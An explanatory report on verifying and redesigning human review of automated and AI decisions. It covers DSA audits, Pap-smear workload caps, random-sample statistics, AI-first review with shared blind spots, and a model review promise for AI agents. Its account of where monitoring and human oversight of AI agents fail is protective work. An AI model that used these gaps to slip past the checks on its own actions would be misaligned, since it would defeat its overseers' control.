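People can also ask a company what it did with their file. In a June 2023 ruling about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that the right of access to personal data covers when and why someone consulted it, though the company doesn't usually have to name the employee. A rejected loan applicant can therefore ask the lender when its staff opened her file. In the UK, the data protection regulator expects employers that use automated recruitment tools to include information about automated decisions when candidates request their data, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

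Each answer covers only one applicant, but applicants can compare answers. If 50 of them asked and the lender had no record of anyone opening 30 of their files, it would have serious trouble defending its promise to review every rejection. The 50 would not be a random sample, so nobody could conclude that the lender skips 60 percent of all files. A record that someone opened a file would be weak evidence of review, since they may have had it open for only four seconds.

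Since 2025, EU rules have let qualified researchers at recognised institutions apply for data that the largest platforms don't publish, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains. Records of when moderators opened and decided complaints would be worth requesting, because the public database of moderation decisions is too unreliable to show whether a person was involved. Platforms may make access difficult. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports the Commission's preliminary view that both companies had made it burdensome for researchers to obtain even public data. Researchers have no comparable right to study reviewers at banks or AI companies.

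### Staff and court documents

Reviewers often know best whether they have time to review. They can describe quotas, shortcuts and pressure from managers that no outside test would reveal, as Cigna's former doctors and Meta's employees did. But one employee may know only one team, and people who speak to reporters are often unhappy with their employer. Accounts from several people in different offices are more convincing, especially when a rota or written target supports them.

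Speaking out is risky for workers. EU law protects those who report breaches of data protection law to their employer or to an authority, but it protects those who go to the press only in narrower circumstances. It may not protect workers who report a broken promise if no law required the company to keep it. Reporters and investigators should ask workers for documents about working conditions rather than customers' files, which contain other people's private information.

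Courts can force a company to hand over such documents. The order for UnitedHealth's records on pay, discipline and performance goes further than any outside test could. Court disclosure is slow, though. The trial over Cigna's 1.2-second reviews is due more than four years after the first press reports about them. Much of what a company produces may also stay confidential, and someone has to suffer a loss and bring a case that survives the first attempts to dismiss it.

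### Independent audits of platforms

Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act give somewhat independent auditors access to a company's internal records, and at least one has reached a direct conclusion about human handling of appeals. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the accounting firm BDO concluded that X complied between August 2024 and June 2025 with Article 20(6), which bars deciding complaints solely by automated means. BDO questioned staff, inspected records from X's complaint system, and found that a qualified employee had made each decision.

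BDO's audit is better evidence than X's own assurance, and HateAid's timings don't contradict the audit, since an hour is long enough for a person to decide. But the published version redacts the description of the records BDO inspected, and the stated procedure didn't check how long employees spent on a complaint or how many errors they noticed. The audit may therefore have missed review that was only nominal. BDO also gave no opinion on how X handles reports of illegal content or how it labels automated decisions on them, because the European Commission was already investigating. HateAid's fastest timings are for those reports.

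For its audit of X, BDO wanted to examine disputes that users had taken to independent settlement bodies, and determined that there had been none. But HateAid had brought two against X, and ADROIT, a settlement body in Malta, told HateAid that it had forwarded one to X by March 2025. The case may have gone missing at ADROIT or at X. An auditor who relies on the company's list of cases can't find one that the company never recorded.

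Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, found similar limits in the first 19 audits. LinkedIn had not documented the systems behind its transparency report well enough for its auditor to verify the figures. The auditor of the online retailer Zalando recalculated the published numbers from internal data and got different results, so audits can uncover errors when the data exist. Auditors also found that X and Booking.com had not complied with the duty to report on their moderation staff, and that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube had only partly complied. Workload calculations that use those staff numbers should allow for mistakes in them.

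The choice of auditor may matter too. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it several negative opinions, including some on matters the Commission was investigating. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X then hired BDO, while most platforms kept their auditors. KPMG, itself an auditor of platforms, notes that X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation in the second round. Because X changed auditors, it is hard to tell whether it fixed the problems or BDO applied a gentler standard.

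However well a platform handles appeals, the process doesn't help users who never learn that they can appeal. In the second round, 43 percent of audits gave a negative opinion on whether the platform met its duty to tell people promptly what it had decided about their report and how they could challenge the decision.

Auditors could draw much stronger conclusions about appeals by filing some complaints themselves, through ordinary accounts and with the platform's general consent. Because they would know the right answer to each complaint and exactly when they sent it, they could check whether it appeared in the platform's records, whether a person had opened it, and whether that person had decided it correctly.

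## What to change when review cannot keep up

An organisation whose reviewers can't keep up has six main choices. The table lists them in recommended order, from keeping the promise in full to giving it up.

| Choice | Cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hire more reviewers | Pay, recruitment and training | The number of items grows faster than the team |
| Slow or limit the AI's output | Less work done, or longer waits | Delay harms the people who are waiting |
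| Send only high-risk or irreversible items to people | Nobody checks the rest | A dangerous item looks routine |
| Review a random sample at a published rate | Most individual errors stay uncorrected | The sample misses a rare disaster |
| Let AI do the first review | Running and testing a second system | Both systems make the same mistakes |
| Withdraw the promise and say so | Lost trust, and perhaps lost customers | The organisation hides the change, or the law still requires a person |

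An organisation that has promised to review everything can keep that promise only by hiring more reviewers or limiting the output. Any other choice changes what customers get, so the organisation should reword the promise before it changes its practice. Leaving the old wording in place would mislead people, possibly unlawfully.

### Hiring

The invented AI company employs about ten reviewers to keep six on shift. It would need about 42 to review all 600 daily flags, or 54 to also cover second opinions and busy days. Before recruiting more than 30 people, it should remove duplicate flags and obvious false alarms, which is cheaper and also reduces alert fatigue.

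Hiring works best when the shortage is small and stable. If the company's flags grow by 30 percent a year, it will need at least 92 employees after three years. Better AI also makes reviewers harder to motivate. Wharton warns that organisations then "either overpay for supervision or quietly lose it", and that some may prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. That would be a poor choice unless the reviewers caught nearly all of the extra errors.

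### Limiting what the AI produces

An organisation that runs its own AI can reduce its use to what its reviewers can check. The company's six reviewers can properly examine 150 flags a day, which is about what 10,000 sessions produce. To stay within that limit, the company would have to give up three-quarters of its agents' work.

In *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), Naito argues for limiting AI output, despite the drawbacks, where errors can do severe harm and no mechanical check can establish the right answer. Naito starts from three premises: people remain legally responsible, a person can examine only so much in a day, and competition keeps pushing AI output up. Naito concludes that once volume persistently exceeds capacity, reviewers keep signing but stop examining, so only the output can be limited. Naito proposes a daily cap on cases per reviewer, a ban on approving items in batches,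 and a forced delay before the approval button works.

The conclusion is too strong, because better tools and more staff raise capacity, and an organisation can let a queue build up instead of approving items without proper review. The paper also contains no measurements of how review declines, and Naito runs a company that sells advice on AI governance. But the argument explains why extra checklists and second signatures can backfire when reviewers are already short of time.

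Patent offices and courts have a harder problem, because they don't control how much other people submit. In a later paper, Naito proposes that such institutions limit what enters review without judging its content. If an AI system chose which submissions deserved attention, its errors would affect who got a review. If people chose, they would use up the time that the limit is meant to protect. The institution would therefore rely on things it can count:

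- It caps the total hours that reviewers spend on review each week and carries unfinished work over.
- It verifies who is submitting and limits how many submissions each person may make.
- It estimates each submission's workload from features such as the number of claims, pages and references. It divides each count by the usual figure for the field, treats results below one as one, and multiplies them. In the simplest version, an application with twice the usual number of all three scores eight.
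- It lets people exceed the limits at a cost in their own time, because rich applicants could easily pay a fee.

Naito gives the example of such a burden as waiting at an office for two hours, or 16 hours for a submission that scores eight times the threshold. Naito offers this only to show that a workable rule exists and does not recommend it.

Applicants tend to adapt to such rules. After the European Patent Office began charging for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. The US patent office adopted a limit of 25 claims in 2007 and withdrew it two years later after a court challenge. A limit on the number of submissions is harder to get around if the institution checks identities. One large preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced a limit of two submissions a month in 2026.

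Naito's simulation suggests that the whole package would delay overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening the review team alone. The simulation's inputs are assumptions, and most of the advantage disappears if applicants learn to game the workload score within about six years.

### When waiting does harm

Limiting the flow of submissions makes people wait, which can hurt them. Even with all of Naito's measures, half of the demand in the simulation's tenth year exceeds capacity in the median run. Naito replies that an overloaded institution already rations review by giving everyone a cursory look, and that open rules are easier to contest. The proposal also protects the legal date of each submission, gives urgent proceedings a separate queue and allows waivers for hardship.

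The harm from letting cases wait depends largely on what happens in the meantime. Waiting works well for patents, because an early filing date preserves much of what the applicant could lose, but it works poorly for a patient who needs a place in a nursing facility this week. If a benefits agency holds back a debt letter until an officer has checked it, the agency bears most of the harm, whereas a patient goes without care while an insurer holds back an approval.

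Organisations that limit the flow of cases to reviewers should apply whichever outcome is safer and easier to reverse while a case waits. For example, a person's benefits would continue, and an agent's request to delete files would stay on hold. If neither outcome is safe, as when a message may contain a real threat, the organisation needs enough reviewers to act quickly.

Another objection is that nominal review is acceptable if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people. Naito answers with an example in which AI triples the applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. The arithmetic is right, but the example leaves out useful approvals, which would also increase. A limit on output would prevent both increases, so an agency has to compare the harm avoided with the benefits lost.

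### Workload limits in smear screening

US laboratories have long worked under a legal limit on human review. In a Pap test (cervical smear), a screener examines cells under a microscope for cancer and the changes that precede it. According to Paxton's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (2010), some laboratories used to pay screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. The Wall Street Journal exposed these "Pap mills" in November 1987, and Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the following year.

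The current US federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours, or just under five minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50. Laboratories must not use the maximum as a performance target. They must also set a personal limit for each screener based on accuracy, reassess it at least every six months, and record each screener's slides and hours.

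To catch missed disease, the rule also requires a second qualified person to re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases that screeners judged negative, before the laboratory reports those results. The sample must include both randomly selected cases and cases from patients with a higher risk of cervical cancer.

Laboratories did not always follow the rule. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory notice that a screener had exceeded her limit. When he found a breach himself, using a calculator, the laboratory had to re-examine all the slides that person had screened that day. He estimated that at least 95 percent of screeners had the legal maximum as their personal limit. Ann Moriarty, another pathologist, said the original numbers had no scientific basis, but she credited the limits with helping to improve quality.

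Imaging software then meant that screeners could report some slides after examining only part of them. *Use of the ThinPrep Imaging System does not alter the frequency* describes a system that selects 22 areas of the slide for the screener. If they all look normal, she reports the slide as negative without examining the rest. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved this system in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day, and gave a competing system a limit of 170 about five years later.

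Laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count slides that needed a full examination after a review of the selected areas. In 2010 the regulators decided that a slide counts as half if the screener reviews only the selected areas, and as one and a half if she also examines it in full. She can reach her limit of 100 with 80 slides of the first kind and 40 of the second. The count roughly reflects the work, but a screener under pressure to finish a quota has a reason to avoid full examinations.

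The right limit is still in dispute. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, the consultant Gill (2012) told a federal advisory committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement. New York has a stricter limit of 80 gynecologic slides a day, but *Specialty Requirements by Category* (New York State Department of Health, 2026) proposes raising it to 100. An organisation that caps its reviewers' caseload should expect to revise the cap whenever their tools change, and should have software block the next case once a reviewer reaches the limit.

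### Reserving people for the most serious items

If the organisation can neither hire enough reviewers nor reduce its output, it can reserve human review for the decisions that matter most. Ghanem suggests five criteria for deciding how much an AI system may do alone: how much harm an action could cause, whether anyone can undo it, how urgent it is, how easily someone can verify it, and whether an attacker may be involved.

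Irreversible actions need approval beforehand, since a review the next day can't bring back deleted data. The organisation should sort items by facts that ordinary software can check, such as the amount of a payment or the type of command, and not only by the AI's estimate of the risk. This sorting can still miss risky items, such as an email that looks routine but may disclose a secret.

Serious cases also take longer than average. If the company's six reviewers received only 100 flags a day but needed 18 minutes for each, the flags would take up all their time.

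### What a random sample can find

Reviewers can estimate how often the AI goes wrong from a random sample, even when they can read only a small share of its output. Suppose they check 300 randomly chosen sessions and find no errors. If a share *p* of all sessions has errors, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. The company can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. At 40,000 sessions a day, almost 400 could still have errors.

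The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error they see. If they catch only 75 percent, the upper limit rises to about 1.3 percent.

The same sample is very unlikely to contain a rare disaster.

| Bad sessions among 40,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 400 | 95 percent |
| 40 | 26 percent |
| 4 | 3 percent |
| 1 | 0.75 percent |

Sampling is good at finding recurring faults, such as software that often misreads payslips. But reviewers would need to read 95 percent of sessions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a particular one, so sampling can't replace a safeguard that blocks a catastrophic action.

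The organisation should publish the number of items reviewed as well as the percentage. Five percent of 200 decisions is ten files, and finding no errors in ten files is compatible with an error rate of up to 26 percent. The sample must also include items that no monitor flagged, to catch errors the monitors missed, just as laboratories re-examine negative smears to catch missed cases. When reviewers find a fault in the sample, the organisation should look for everyone else it affected.

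### Letting AI do the first review

An AI reviewer can read everything, at any hour, without getting tired. Ghanem, who argues for keeping people in certain roles, cites a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. With no human help allowed, the finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and 18 real ones that nobody had known about, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

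AI can also improve human review by showing people where to look. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) reports a trial of smear-screening software at four laboratories, where teams reviewed 1,994 slides by microscope and later with images selected by the AI. With the AI, they recognised 81.5 percent of high-grade lesions and cancers, up from 74.0 percent, but their false alarms rose from 2.8 to 5.2 percent of the other slides. At one laboratory, the teams detected fewer abnormal slides with the AI than without it.

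Hologic sells the system, and about 36 percent of the slides in its trial were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening. The AI-assisted review also always came last, so practice may have improved its results. Still, the result is evidence against insisting that people work without AI.

The main argument against AI first review is that the reviewing system may miss the same errors the original system makes. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models, which found that the models made broadly the same coding errors. Other research found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Buying the reviewer from a different company may not help much, because competing models are often trained on overlapping data. In Litvak's test with planted errors, there were seven that every AI system missed, and all seven were omissions.

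Ghanem proposes a way to measure this:

Coincident-failure ratio = share of the system's own errors that the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that it misses

If an AI reviewer misses 10 percent of the errors that people plant but 30 percent of those the original system makes, a test with planted errors alone would understate the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by a factor of three. A ratio of one between the two miss rates would mean that the two systems fail independently.

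People share blind spots too. In an older experiment, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The best second check may therefore be a different method, such as a simple program that compares the income on a payslip with the income in the loan file. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that programs can verify much software, but checking legal work requires a qualified practitioner.

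AI-first review changes the promise if the software decides which cases people see. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* explains that the smear software selects cells, but a person must look at the whole selection and make the diagnosis, so a person still reviews every case. With Anthropic's transcripts, and increasingly with Meta's content moderation, people review only the cases the software passes on. An organisation that works this way should say so, and have people check a random sample of what the software dismissed.

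### Withdrawing the promise

If the organisation can't keep its promise through any of these choices, it should withdraw it openly, as Anthropic did when it replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check. Customers who relied on human review need notice and time to leave. The organisation still owes a review of every item it received under the old wording. If the invented company withdrew its promise after 30 days with six reviewers, it would have 13,500 flags left to read, about 90 days' work. Withdrawing a promise doesn't remove any legal duty to involve a person.

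### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose the company's website says, "Our team carefully reviews flagged activity." The company decides to keep its six reviewers and combine several of the remedies. It expects agents to attempt about 80 irreversible flagged actions a day. Its new promise could read as follows.

| Part of the promise | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | "A person reviews every flagged action that we could not undo, such as deleting customer data, before the agent carries it out. Software alone handles other flags, except those in the random sample." |
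| Rate | "A person also reviews a random sample of 1 in 1,000 of all other sessions, whether or not software has flagged them." |
| Time limit | "We complete each review within 24 hours. Flagged actions that we could not undo stay on hold until a reviewer approves them." |
| Reviewers' powers | "Reviewers see the full transcript. They can refuse the action or stop the agent without asking a manager." |
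| Maximum load | "No reviewer handles more than 25 items per shift. This is a limit and not a target." |
| What stops | "If 150 items are waiting, or any item has waited for more than 24 hours, we start no new sessions that could take such actions until fewer than 50 items remain." |
| Publication | "Each month we publish how many items were due, opened and late, and what share of planted errors our reviewers caught." |

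The sample adds about 40 sessions a day, for a total of 120 items. At 12 minutes each, they take 24 of the six reviewers' 30 hours, which leaves some room for busy days. If the number of flagged irreversible actions doubled to 160 a day, the queue would grow by 50 a day and reach the limit of 150 in about three days. The company would then have to start no more of those sessions while it hired more reviewers, fixed the cause of the extra flags or published a different promise.
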